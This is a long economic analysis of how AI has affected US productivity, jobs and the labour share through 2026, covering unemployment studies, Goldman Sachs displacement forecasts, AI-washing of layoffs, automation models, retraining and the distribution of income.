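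The information sector, which includes software publishing, telecoms and data processing, shows how hard it is to separate these causes. Between late 2022 and mid-2026, its output rose 35% while its payrolls fell 10%, so output per job rose by half. Job cuts account for about a quarter of that rise and higher output for the rest. The St. Louis Fed calculates that the sector's productivity grew 13.7% in the year to mid-2026. But the sector also sells AI services and the computing they run on, so higher customer spending on AI raises its output whether or not its own staff use AI well.

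Investment can also raise labour productivity without raising total factor productivity (TFP), and US spending on AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1% of GDP. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) found no break from recent levels in TFP growth. The lab tracks twelve signs that AI might be causing explosive growth, and as of May it saw no evidence of seven, mild evidence of three and strong evidence of two. One of those two is a rise in capital's share of income, which was already on a long upward trend before generative AI.

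### Unemployment in the most exposed occupations

*What is really happening to jobs*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, uses the government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment across occupations by how much AI can affect them. Since 2022, the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points for the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points for the least exposed. If AI were putting many people out of work, the rise should have been larger for the most exposed. The brief concludes that the labour market is softening in general rather than losing jobs to AI.

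The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, reached a similar conclusion in its 14 October analysis, which found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, as EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports. The mix of occupations also did not clearly shift with AI's arrival. Occupations exposed to AI differ from others in many ways that could hide an effect, but a follow-up by Yale's researchers adjusted for such differences and still found no effect, according to the Stanford lab.

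Another objection is that exposure scores mix jobs that AI has changed with jobs where hardly anyone uses it, which would dilute any effect. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic therefore built a measure called "observed exposure", which accounts for how people actually use AI at work. They too found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, according to Digital Watch's *AI exposure highlights jobs most at risk*. They did see signs that employers were hiring fewer people aged 22–25 into those jobs. They estimate the fall at about 14%, but it is barely statistically significant.

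All three studies are limited by the household survey, which assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A graduate who applies for accounting jobs and gets none has no last job, and so doesn't raise the unemployment rate for accountants. An accountant who loses her job and becomes a waitress counts as employed, and one who retires early drops out of the figures. The comparison can detect a wave of layoffs but may miss a fall in hiring, which is the main change in the payroll records. So these studies don't really contradict the 19% gap for young workers. Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6% in early 2026, which SIEPR notes is 1.6 points higher than three years earlier.

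Comparing rises in percentage points can also mislead because office workers, who are more exposed to AI, usually have lower unemployment than manual workers. If unemployment started at 2.5% in the exposed group and 5% in the other, for example, SIEPR's figures would mean relative rises of 31% and 17%. Unemployment in manual jobs also usually rises more when the economy slows, so an equal rise in both groups is slightly worse for office workers than it looks.

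Studies of firms and industries have found conflicting links between AI use and employment. Goldman Sachs found that among industries outside manufacturing, those that use AI more have weaker job growth and higher unemployment. SIEPR cites a study by the payments company Ramp in which firms that bought AI tools increased employment by 10% over the next two years. Both findings could be true even if AI caused neither. Firms that are already growing have more money for new software, and the industries that use AI most include technology, which was still cutting staff it had hired during the pandemic.

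### Why the layoffs and the construction jobs can't be netted

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. It also estimated that construction jobs linked to data centres had risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the trend in construction generally. Lichtenberg (2026), who reports both figures in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, warns that they aren't comparable. The difference between them, 111,000, therefore doesn't measure how many jobs AI has added.

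The layoff figure is a running total, so someone dismissed in 2023 still counts even if she found a better job a month later. It also leaves out jobs that firms left unfilled. The construction figure is Goldman's estimate of how far employment at a given moment exceeds the level it would have expected, so it depends on how Goldman calculated the trend. Electricians are no longer counted once the data centre is finished and they move on. The figure can also change quickly, and was 212,000 in June.

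The jobs lost and the jobs gained also belong to different people. A graphic designer who loses her job to an image generator gains nothing from a new job for an electrician in Louisiana. In the task model, the productivity effect and new tasks come from using a technology, so they should last as long as firms use it. The electrician's job comes from building the machines, and that construction boom lasts only as long as the investment does.

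Goldman has also tried to estimate a net effect directly. In June it put the drag from AI at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries. In October its economist Joseph Briggs estimated that employment in the most exposed industries had run about 10,000 jobs below its long-run trend over three months, and that hiring for AI-related construction had roughly offset the shortfall. Both estimates are tiny relative to the more than 160 million people at work. Even 11,000 jobs a month for a year would be less than 0.1% of employment.

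### Do companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway?

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, tracks the reasons employers give when they announce job cuts. In May 2026 employers cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts, about 40% of the month's total. In October they cited it for 1,265, the lowest monthly number of the year. Through September AI had been the most common reason, with 120,136 cuts, but market and economic conditions have since overtaken it.

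AI's capabilities can't easily explain a 97% fall in five months, because the models kept improving and more firms were using them. A few large announcements probably dominate the count, since May alone accounted for almost a third of the total through September. Companies may also have become less willing to name AI as a reason.

Critics call it "AI-washing" when a company blames AI for job cuts it would have made anyway. Blaming AI makes a chief executive sound more capable than admitting to having hired too many people. SIEPR notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI has accused technology companies of this, and that the investor Marc Andreessen calls AI an excuse for overstaffed firms. Both men have money in AI and would rather not see it blamed for unemployment, but SIEPR reports that labour economists are also sceptical of companies' claims that AI caused the cuts.

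Some companies cut jobs to pay for AI rather than because AI can do the work. Mark Ma, who describes his research in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), studied hundreds of announcements by US public companies over five years. Announcements of AI-related job cuts and AI investment became more frequent together, and some companies laid people off first to free up money for the investment. The average share-price reaction was close to zero, although shares in a few companies, such as the payments firm Block, jumped.

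Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm made the same distinction in April, saying that whether or not AI was replacing the jobs, the money for them was going to AI. The worker is no better off in either case, but job cuts that pay for AI should ease when a company stops building data centres, while automation would continue.

The charge of AI-washing seems fair for many of the announced layoffs, though nobody has measured how many. The number of jobs lost to AI could still exceed 208,000, because announcements leave out merged roles and unfilled posts. Human resources executives told researchers cited by SIEPR that AI's effects are clearer in these changes. There is no good way to tell whether this omission is larger than the overcount from AI-washing.

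### How many firms use AI, and what they say it has done

Surveys of AI use differ so much that people can find a figure to support almost any view:

| Who the survey counts | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| US workplaces (Census Bureau, reported in December 2026) | 25% |
| Employed people, in a national household survey | Over 40% |
| Clients of Ramp that pay for AI | Over 50% |
| Employees, as estimated by US executives | Over 80% |

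Much of the difference comes from whether a survey counts firms or employees. If one firm with 900 employees uses AI and nine firms with ten employees each don't, then 10% of firms use AI, but 91% of employees work at a firm that does. Large firms are ahead, and more than half of workplaces with over 250 people expect to use AI within six months. Ramp's clients include too many technology companies to represent the country. A Federal Reserve review cited by SIEPR found good reasons to favour the Census figures. It also found that the surveys agree much more closely once researchers weight them all by employment.

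Over 60% of workplaces in computing and publishing use AI. The Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025 to cover AI use in any business function, so part of the apparent growth since 2023 comes from the new wording. Adoption is now 2.3 percentage points above what firms predicted six months earlier. The Stanford lab, which collects surveys of individuals from Gallup and others, finds that AI use at work has generally risen, though some recent surveys show a fall.

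Few of these firms report large effects. In the Census survey, 5% of firms say AI has changed their employment, and as many report gains as losses. SIEPR reports that 80% of executives surveyed by the Atlanta Fed said AI had not yet altered their headcount or improved productivity, and Ma cites an Atlanta Fed study in which about 90% had seen no productivity gain so far. A McKinsey survey found most businesses still experimenting, with only a few large companies using AI widely.

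Executives may not know how AI has affected employment at their companies, because they can see that they employ fewer people than last year but not how many they would have employed without AI. Their answers still fit the experiments, in which most of the time AI saved on a task was lost before the product was finished.

### How large an effect could go unseen

Large-scale displacement would show clearly in national statistics. Output grew by 2.6% in the year to the third quarter. If AI had taken over 5% of all working hours that year and output had grown at the same rate, hours would have fallen by 5% and productivity would have risen by about 8%. Instead, hours rose by 0.2% and productivity by 2.4%. Displacement should also lower pay and raise unemployment in exposed occupations relative to others.

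Household surveys can give a rough idea of how many people AI might have displaced. The table assumes a labour force of 172 million and takes everyone displaced from the most exposed fifth of it. It also assumes that all of them are still looking for work:

| People displaced and still looking | Added to national unemployment rate | Added to rate for the most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.06 points | 0.3 points |
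| 500,000 | 0.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 1 million | 0.6 points | 2.9 points |
| 3 million | 1.7 points | 8.7 points |

In SIEPR's comparison, unemployment rose by 0.08 percentage points less for the most exposed fifth than for the least exposed. That is very hard to reconcile with a million displaced people still looking for work. Half a million would be possible only if something else had raised unemployment in the least exposed jobs by about as much as AI raised it in the most exposed. High interest rates may have caused some of that increase, since they hurt construction in particular. Ordinary fluctuations could easily hide an effect of 100,000 people.

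Monthly job counts are even less sensitive. In 2025 the government revised its first estimate of each month's job growth by 53,000 on average, according to Econbrowser's *The Employment Release and Business Cycle Indicators* (2026). That is almost five times Goldman's estimate of AI's monthly drag on job growth, so the drag could double without anyone noticing in a single report.

These limits apply only to people still looking for work. AI could have affected many more who took a worse job, stayed in education or stopped looking, and this would not show up in unemployment or the job count. A growing economy also makes such losses easier to absorb. Briggs points out that automation has historically displaced workers mostly in downturns, when companies are cutting staff anyway, and the United States has not had a recession since AI agents came into wide use.

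## How fast displacement could come and where displaced workers go

Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs thinks AI is reducing US employment only very slightly now, but he expects it to eventually displace up to 9% of workers, or about 15 million people. In *How will AI impact the labor market*, a Goldman Sachs podcast recorded in June 2026, he gave a ten-year timeline for this and predicted that new jobs would eventually absorb everyone displaced. Absorbing that many people in three years would be much harder, and workers who find new jobs may earn less than before.

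### How Goldman gets to 9%

Briggs starts from Goldman's forecast that AI will raise productivity by 15% once firms have fully adopted it. He then looks at what happened to jobs when earlier technologies raised productivity. 赵, in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes the method. Each 1% of productivity growth that came from technology pushed an extra 0.5–0.6% of workers out of their jobs and cut hiring by about 0.2% of employment. For a 15% gain, that means

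workers displaced = 15 × 0.6% = 9%

lost hiring = 15 × 0.2% = 3%

The lower figure of 0.5% gives 7.5%, so 9% is the top of the range. Goldman previously estimated 6–7%, with the same 15% productivity gain. According to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026), the older method measured how many people were unemployed, while the new one counts the flow of people out of jobs, which also includes people who quickly find other work and people who stop looking. The increase therefore comes from a change in what Goldman counts and doesn't show that the bank has become more pessimistic about AI.

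The weakest number is probably the 15%, which is itself a forecast. If AI raised productivity by only 5%, the same method would give 3%. The method also assumes that AI displaces as many people per unit of productivity as earlier technologies did. This assumption would be too optimistic if, as Korinek and Suh expect, AI can also do the new jobs.

Briggs also examined 25 occupations that technology had hit especially hard, including proofreaders, file clerks, travel agents and bank tellers. Their employment fell by about 25% on average in five years, and employment of photo processors fell by almost 60%. Goldman chose these occupations because technology had reduced the need for them, so their losses show the effects of severe disruption rather than the likely losses in a typical exposed occupation.

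In most of the 25, jobs disappeared mainly because more people left or lost them, and weaker hiring mattered less. US payroll records since 2022 show the opposite pattern for young workers in AI-exposed jobs. One possible reason is that the United States hasn't yet had the kind of year in which firms usually lay off workers because of automation.

### Layoffs that wait for a recession

Briggs found that firms tend to automate and cut staff when the economy slows. The main evidence, described in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), is that the share of Americans in routine jobs such as clerk, secretary and machine operator held steady while the economy grew, but dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and never recovered. In the 25 disrupted occupations, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each point that national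 unemployment rose. A recession that raised unemployment by three points would therefore reduce employment in such an occupation by about an extra 12%.

Goldman's David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei cite the explanation that companies use recessions to restructure and lay off people in their less productive areas. This is plausible, since a firm with more orders than it can handle has little time to reorganise, while one that is losing money has idle staff and an urgent need to save. But four recessions are a small sample, and factories lay people off in recessions whether or not they automate. The jobs' failure to return is better evidence of automation than the layoffs themselves, although after 2001 Chinese competition also kept many factory jobs from returning.

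If Briggs is right, low layoffs in 2026 are little comfort. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that new claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, which Goldman calls the lowest four-week average on record. Goldman doesn't forecast a recession in 2027 and expects one more year of few layoffs before AI displaces people in larger numbers. But low layoffs fit this forecast no better than they fit the view that AI won't displace many people. A recession in which office jobs exposed to AI held up as well as other jobs would count strongly against the forecast.

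### How other forecasts have fared

Forecasts of job losses from AI differ partly because they count different things:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (May 2025) | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% | 2026 to 2030 |
| McKinsey Global Institute | 6–16 million Americans may need to change occupation | 2035 |
| Joseph Briggs (October 2026) | Up to 9% of workers displaced, nearly all of whom find other work | Over about ten years |
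| Daron Acemoglu (June 2026) | Net job losses of less than 2–4% | 2031 |

Amodei's forecast has more than three years left to run, but unemployment has not moved towards the level he predicted. For the rate to rise from 4% to 10% by May 2030, the number of unemployed people would have to grow by about 250,000 a month, net of those who find jobs. His forecast for entry-level jobs looks more accurate, because employment among young people in occupations exposed to AI has fallen, though by about a fifth rather than half. He has since moved towards the more hopeful view that people will do more of the work that AI leaves to them.

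Other AI and technology executives have expected faster change than has happened. Sam Altman said that customer support would be "totally gone" (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*). The outsourcing industry in the Philippines, which depends heavily on that work, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing in late 2026 (The Straits Times, 2026, *AI was supposed to kill this industry*). In February 2026, Jack Dorsey cut nearly half the staff of the payments firm Block and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) quotes him as a sign of where firms are heading, but in September employers laid off only 1% of their workers.

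Sceptics of rapid displacement have been more accurate so far. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the core of many jobs will shrink while the checking and supervision around it grow. The political writer Richard Hanania argues that managers keep people for reasons unrelated to output, such as having someone to boss around or to share the blame. He also points out that world economic growth was no faster in 2023–2025 than in the 2010s. But most of 2023–2025 came before AI agents, so growth in those years is weak evidence about the next five. Managers who keep unnecessary staff in a good year may also be unable to afford them in a recession.

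Acemoglu and Briggs disagree less than it seems from their numbers. Briggs counts everyone who is displaced, including people who start another job a month later, while Acemoglu counts only net job losses. Both could be right if 9% of workers lost their jobs and most of them found new work. Acemoglu expects the losses mainly in customer service and back-office work, which employ eight or nine million Americans. He expects larger losses over 10–15 years if firms keep investing in AI that replaces workers rather than helping them.

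Goldman Sachs' short-term forecasting record is also mixed. In *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (March 2026), Briggs said AI would be the big labour story of the year and projected that unemployment would rise slightly to 4.5%, but it was 4.0% in November.

### Fifteen million people in ten years or in three

Spread over ten years, 15 million displaced workers come to 125,000 a month. Over three years, they come to about 417,000. In September 2026 US employers laid off 1.6 million people and hired 5.4 million, according to the Labor Department figures that Lichtenberg reports. How much unemployment results depends on how long people take to find work:

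people out of work because of AI = people displaced each month × months of searching

The last two columns apply this formula to a labour force of 172 million:

| Pace | Displaced each month | Share of normal layoffs | Share of normal hires | Added unemployment, 6-month search | Added unemployment, 12-month search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 125,000 | 8% | 2% | 0.4 points | 0.9 points |
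| Three years | 417,000 | 26% | 8% | 1.5 points | 2.9 points |

Briggs expects AI to add less than one percentage point to the unemployment rate if displacement takes ten years and most people find work within twelve months, which agrees with the first row. If displacement takes three years instead, a twelve-month job search adds about as much unemployment as an ordinary recession.

Faster displacement would probably also lengthen job searches, because more people would compete for each vacancy. If tripling the pace also doubled the search from six months to twelve, the number out of work would rise from 750,000 to 5 million.

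New jobs would also have to appear faster. Briggs notes that the United States creates about 30 million jobs a year and loses about 29 million, so creating them 5% faster would add an extra 1.5 million a year, or 15 million in a decade. To add those 15 million in three years, employers would have to create jobs 17% faster, with less time to find customers and train people for the new work. An occupation that shrinks over ten years can do so partly because older people retire and fewer young people enter, but if it shrinks as much in three years, it has to lose many more people in mid-career.

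These comparisons make the problem look easier than it is. Many of the 30 million new jobs replace similar jobs elsewhere, as when one restaurant opens and another closes. The waiter can move to the new restaurant, but if AI takes over bookkeeping at every firm, a bookkeeper can't find the same work by changing employers.

Monthly layoff figures also include people whose seasonal jobs ended or who were fired for poor work. A Labor Department survey counts only people who lost a job because their employer closed or moved, ran short of work or abolished their position. It found 7.4 million of them in 2023–2025, or about 206,000 a month (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). Another 125,000 a month would increase that figure by 61%, and another 417,000 would triple it. The survey probably misses some people who lost a job two or three years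 ago and soon found another, so the true percentage increases would be somewhat smaller.

### How steady progress could cause sudden job losses

Neil Thompson of MIT, who appears on the same podcast as Briggs, compares AI to a rising tide rather than a crashing wave. His research suggests that AI improves gradually at many tasks, so workers and firms can see the changes coming. But *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) shows that even steady progress in AI can lead to sudden job losses.

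In the model, firms combine people and AI systems with different skills. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers the reverse. A team's weaker skill limits its output, so a balanced team of coders and writers produces almost three times as much per person as a team of coders alone. By combining skills, people can compete with an AI that is better than the average person working alone. Each worker also has a coordination score, which determines how well output holds up as a team grows.

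What happens to jobs depends on whether people and AI work in the same firms:

- In the first example, they work together. As the AI's skill at both tasks rises from 3 to 3.3, the firm gradually reduces its human specialists from 4.6 to none.
- In the second, the AI's skills stay at 4 and its coordination improves from 0.80. All twelve human specialists keep their jobs until it reaches about 0.85. At that point firms staffed only by AI become cheaper than firms staffed only by people, and all twelve lose their jobs at once.

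Suppose human firms can provide a service for $100. They keep their customers when the cost at AI firms falls by $29, from $130 to $101, but lose them all when it falls by another $2, to $99.

Falling wages may give some warning of job losses. In a version of the model with one kind of worker, where human and AI firms compete, wages fall steadily as AI improves, but employment collapses only when wages reach the lowest level people will accept. Azar and colleagues found lower pay in exposed US occupations without any detectable fall in employment, which is consistent with the model's early stage but also with other explanations.

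The collapse is abrupt because every human firm in the example has the same costs and customers switch immediately. In reality, costs vary between firms. If they ranged from $80 to $120 at human firms, and the cost at AI firms fell by 10% a year, AI firms would take about four years to go from matching the most expensive human firm to matching the cheapest. If the AI firms' cost halved every year, it would take about seven months. Long contracts and regulation would slow the switch to AI firms. An overnight collapse is therefore unlikely, but an occupation could still disappear faster than the people in it can retrain.

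The second path also requires AI systems that can run a business together, and so far they coordinate badly. Imas and colleagues cite estimates implying that ten times as many AI agents produce only three to five times as much, although this ignores the value of finishing sooner. They stress that their examples are not forecasts. Freelancing may be the closest real case, since freelancers work alone and an AI system can compete with them directly. The researchers cite studies that found that jobs and earnings for freelancers on online platforms fell after generative AI arrived.

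### What losing a job costs

People who lose a long-held job usually lose more from lower pay afterwards than from the months without work. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan used Pennsylvania records from 1974 to 1986 to follow people who lost their jobs in large layoffs after at least six years with the same employer. Several years later, these workers still earned about 25% less than if they had kept their jobs. The losses were large even for those who found work at similar firms.

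Someone who earned $60,000 a year would lose $150,000 if their earnings fell by 25% for ten years, compared with $30,000, before benefits, from six months without work. Pennsylvania's steel industry was collapsing in those years and jobs were scarce, so the losses may be smaller in a healthier economy. People who have spent less time in a job also tend to lose less.

Goldman's Mei produced some of the first evidence about people who lost AI-exposed jobs, using the government's survey of displaced workers, which covered more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. Those who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Workers aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer to return to full-time work, and younger workers about three weeks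 longer. Lichtenberg adds that the new job tends to be exposed to AI too, though he gives no figure. If so, some of these people may be displaced again.

These early results describe people's situation in January 2026, when few of those displaced in 2025 had been out of work for a full year, so the one-year figure probably depends on a small number of people. AI also may not have caused these layoffs. Mei compared people by the kind of job they lost, and a general shortage of office vacancies would lengthen their search in the same way.

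Goldman's older research uses data going back to 1979 on people who lost their jobs to earlier technologies. Their real earnings grew more slowly than those of other displaced workers, and they remained more likely to become unemployed again. Over ten years, the losses were about half as large for young, college-educated and urban workers as for the rest. That is mildly encouraging for workers displaced by AI, since AI affects many people with degrees. But the survey covers only people who had a job to lose, so it leaves out graduates who can't get a first one.

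Pay after a layoff seems to be getting worse generally. Among people who lost a long-held full-time job in 2023–2025 and found another, about 49% earned at least as much as before, compared with about 62% in the previous survey. Unusually fast wage growth in the earlier period may explain part of the difference.

### Where call-centre workers go

Call centres are a good place to look for displacement because answering customers' questions was one of the first jobs firms gave to chatbots. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment had not fallen year on year since at least 2009, but it has done so in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest.

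Call centres have so far lost about 2% of their jobs a year, which is slow by historical standards, compared with between 5% and 6% for Goldman's 25 disrupted occupations. Call-centre jobs could be falling worldwide despite growth in the Philippines, because the decline began in rich countries and firms there may still be moving some of the remaining work abroad. The Philippine figures also include other kinds of outsourcing.

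AI is a likely but unproven cause of the recent weakness in call-centre employment in middle-income countries. Call-centre employment there grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or fell while other office employment kept growing, so a general slump in office work can't be the reason.

Few of the people who leave get into the growing office jobs. In the middle-income countries in the study, only 10.8% of those who change jobs move into technical support, customer success (helping business clients use a product) or software and data, where median pay is 7–13% higher. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay, and many of those jobs are also exposed to AI. These figures include people who chose to leave, so workers who lost their jobs may have done worse.

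Job displacement matters more in poorer countries than the number of jobs suggests. The entry-level office jobs most exposed to automation have been a route into secure work for women and young people, according to International Labour Organization research cited by Revelio Labs.

### Can firms automate more than is good for them?

Displaced workers are also customers, and when they earn less, they spend less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that firms can automate so much that this lost spending lowers their own profits, even if every firm foresees the loss.

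Suppose a worker costs $100 a day and AI can do the same job for $30. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and so has $70 a day less, half of which would have been spent on this industry's products. Automating the job saves the firm $70 a day and costs the industry $35 in sales. If the industry has seven equal firms, the one that automates loses only $5 of those sales, and its six rivals lose the other $30. A firm therefore has a reason to automate even if the industry as a whole loses.

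Each further job is harder to automate, so firms stop at some point:

share each firm automates = (saving − lost sales / number of firms) / k

share that would be best for all firms together = (saving − lost sales) / k

Here k measures how quickly the cost of fitting AI into the firm rises. If k is 100 and there are many firms, each automates 70% of its jobs, though all would make more profit if each automated only 35%. An agreement to automate less would fail, because each firm gains by breaking it whatever the others do.

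This result depends heavily on how much of their pay displaced workers recover:

| Share of lost pay recovered | Share each firm automates | Best share for all firms together |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 35% |
| 75% | 70% | 58% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 120% | 70% | 80% |

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume, for illustration, that displaced workers recover 30% of their earlier pay, and at that level firms automate twice as much as they should. The Pennsylvania workers eventually recovered about 75%, and at that level firms automate about a fifth too much. If displaced workers end up in better-paid jobs, firms automate too little.

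The assumption that people spend half their income on the products of the industry they work in matters as much, and few people do. If the share is 5%, the best level of automation is 67%, very close to what firms choose. A share of one half makes sense only if the "industry" is a large part of the economy, and then it matters that owners also spend and invest their profits. The basic model assumes they spend none of their profits in the industry, and the paper acknowledges that the problem is smaller if they spend some there. A central bank can also cut interest rates when spending is too low. US output is growing and prices are up 3.7% over the year, so there is little sign of a spending shortage now, though one could develop if displacement were fast and new jobs paid badly.

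In this model, a universal basic income or a tax on profits wouldn't change how much firms automate, because neither changes what a firm gains from automating one more job. A tax on each automated job, equal to the sales that rivals lose ($30 in the seven-firm example), would remove the problem. Helping displaced workers recover more of their lost pay would reduce it.

### Retraining and wage insurance

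Retraining can help, but the results vary widely. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) studied a US programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Those who got help, which included training, earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar people who were turned down, but they no longer earned more by the end of the decade. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials of programmes that train people for good jobs in particular industries, and found earnings gains of 12–34%. These programmes screened applicants and mostly served low-paid workers, so an experienced accountant might not gain as much.

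Wage insurance pays people part of the difference when they take a job that pays less than their old one. The same trade programme offered it to workers aged 50 and over, and covered half the gap for up to two years. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people on either side of the age limit. Those who qualified were roughly 8–17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years and earned more in the long run, mainly because they returned to work sooner.

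All these programmes were small compared with the job market around them. Someone who retrains as a medical technician may get a post that another applicant would have filled, and a study that follows only the trainees and a comparison group can miss the other applicant's loss. If 417,000 people a month were looking for new careers, many would choose the same few occupations, and each would probably gain less from retraining.

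## Who receives the gains

Even if every displaced worker found an equally good job, most of the extra income from AI could still go to company owners rather than workers. In the United States, workers' share of income has reached a record low, but much of the decline happened before generative AI existed.

### Four ways productivity growth reaches people

A firm that produces more per hour can pay its workers more, charge its customers less or keep the gain as profit for its owners. Governments can then redistribute income through taxes, benefits and public services.

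In the clerks' office, AI that does 30% of the work for free saves 30 cents on every dollar of claims handling. If other offices compete for the business, the price falls by 30 cents and customers get the whole saving. An office without competitors can leave its price at a dollar and keep the 30 cents as profit. If the remaining clerks are hard to replace or have a strong union, they may get part of the saving as higher pay.

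Someone whose pay stays the same while prices halve can buy twice as much, just as if their pay had doubled. But prices don't all fall together. If rent stays the same and everything else halves in price, a household that spends a third of its budget on rent can buy 50% more, while one that spends half can buy only 33% more. Poorer tenants usually spend a larger share of their income on rent, so they would gain less.

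Income from capital includes profits, interest and rent. In Wabenga Yango's model, better AI raises the return on every kind of capital, with the largest increase for AI systems. Only people with savings benefit from these higher returns.

### When output triples and the labour share halves

Total labour income is output multiplied by the labour share. When output grows, labour income falls only if the labour share shrinks by a larger factor. If output triples, for example, the labour share would have to drop below a third of its old level for labour income to fall.

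Suppose AI triples output from 100 to 300 while the labour share drops from 60% to 30%. These amounts are already adjusted for prices:

| | Before | After | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour income | 60 | 90 | 1.5 |
| Capital income | 40 | 210 | 5.25 |
| Total | 100 | 300 | 3 |

If the number of workers stays the same, the income of a household that lives entirely on an average wage rises by 50%. The income of a household with an average wage and an average holding of capital triples. The wage-only household can buy more than before, but its income drops from 60% of the average to 30%, so it will find it harder to compete for things in fixed supply, such as a home in a good location.

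To give every household the same proportional gain, the government would have to triple labour income to 180. It could do this by taking 90 of the 210 in capital income and paying it out in proportion to wages. Owners would keep 120, which is also three times what they had before. The rate of this extra tax is

tax rate = 1 − old capital share / new capital share = 1 − 40/70 = 43%

The calculation assumes that owners invest as much as they would without the tax. If they invest less, output won't reach 300. But households without capital would still be better off with the tax as long as output stayed above 150, because 60% of 150 is the 90 they would get without it.

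### Who owns the capital

Few US households own close to the average amount of shares. According to the Federal Reserve's wealth accounts, the richest 10% of households own close to 90% of shares and mutual funds, and the poorest half own about 1%. More than half of families own some shares, mainly through retirement accounts, but typically not enough to replace a salary.

If the richest tenth own 90% of all capital in the tripling example and everyone earns the same wage, the richest tenth's share of total income rises from 42% to 66%. Their income grows 4.7-fold, while the other nine-tenths become 76% richer on average. The 90% assumption overstates the concentration of capital, because homes are also capital and more people own them. But the example also ignores the higher wages that the richest households earn.

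### The falling US labour share

The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the labour share at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026. It was about 65% in the early 1950s, according to Hiring Lab, and 63.9% at the start of 2000, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026). The 2000 figure comes from an older edition of the data, so comparisons with it are approximate, but nearly all of the fall seems to have happened since 2000.

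A different official measure gives a lower figure. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country. If the share stays below half for the whole year, it will be the first such year since 1929, according to Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026). The BLS figure is higher partly because it also includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn for their work.

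If workers received 63.9% of today's output instead of 52.7%, their total pay would be about 21% higher. By the tax formula above, giving labour and capital equal proportional gains since 2000 would take an extra tax of about 24% on the output that doesn't go to workers. Some of that output goes to replacing worn-out equipment and paying business taxes, so the rate on income that owners can spend would be higher.

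Economists have blamed the fall on earlier automation, foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of very profitable firms that employ few people. AI can't have caused most of it, because ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022.

AI may have contributed to the more recent fall in the labour share, which dropped by one percentage point between the first and third quarters of 2026. In the year to the third quarter, non-financial corporations' profit per unit of output rose 18.7%, while their labour cost per unit fell 0.8%. Automation would produce this pattern, but so would any period in which companies' sales grow faster than their wage bills. The BLS also revises the quarterly figures after publication. It first put the labour share for early 2026 at 54.1%, then lowered it to 53.7%.

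### Has pay kept up with productivity?

The labour share doesn't show how pay is divided among workers. The Economic Policy Institute's *The Productivity–Pay Gap* therefore compares productivity with the pay and benefits of private-sector workers who don't supervise others, about 80% of the workforce. The institute receives some union funding. Its index, adjusted for inflation, implies these growth rates:

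| Period | Productivity, annual growth | Typical pay, annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 to end of 1979 | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| End of 1979 to end of 2022 | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| End of 2022 to early 2026 | 2.2% | 1.5% |

The gap has widened slightly more slowly since ChatGPT's release than over the previous four decades. This is some evidence that AI has not suddenly shifted income away from typical workers. But high inflation had cut real pay in 2022, so pay growth since the release is measured from a low base.

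The size of the gap between pay and productivity depends on whether economists measure average or median pay. If five people each earn $20 an hour and one gets a rise to $70, average pay goes up by 50%, but the median (the pay of the person in the middle) doesn't change. Average pay falls behind productivity mainly when the labour share falls. Median pay can also fall behind when the best-paid workers get most of the increase in pay.

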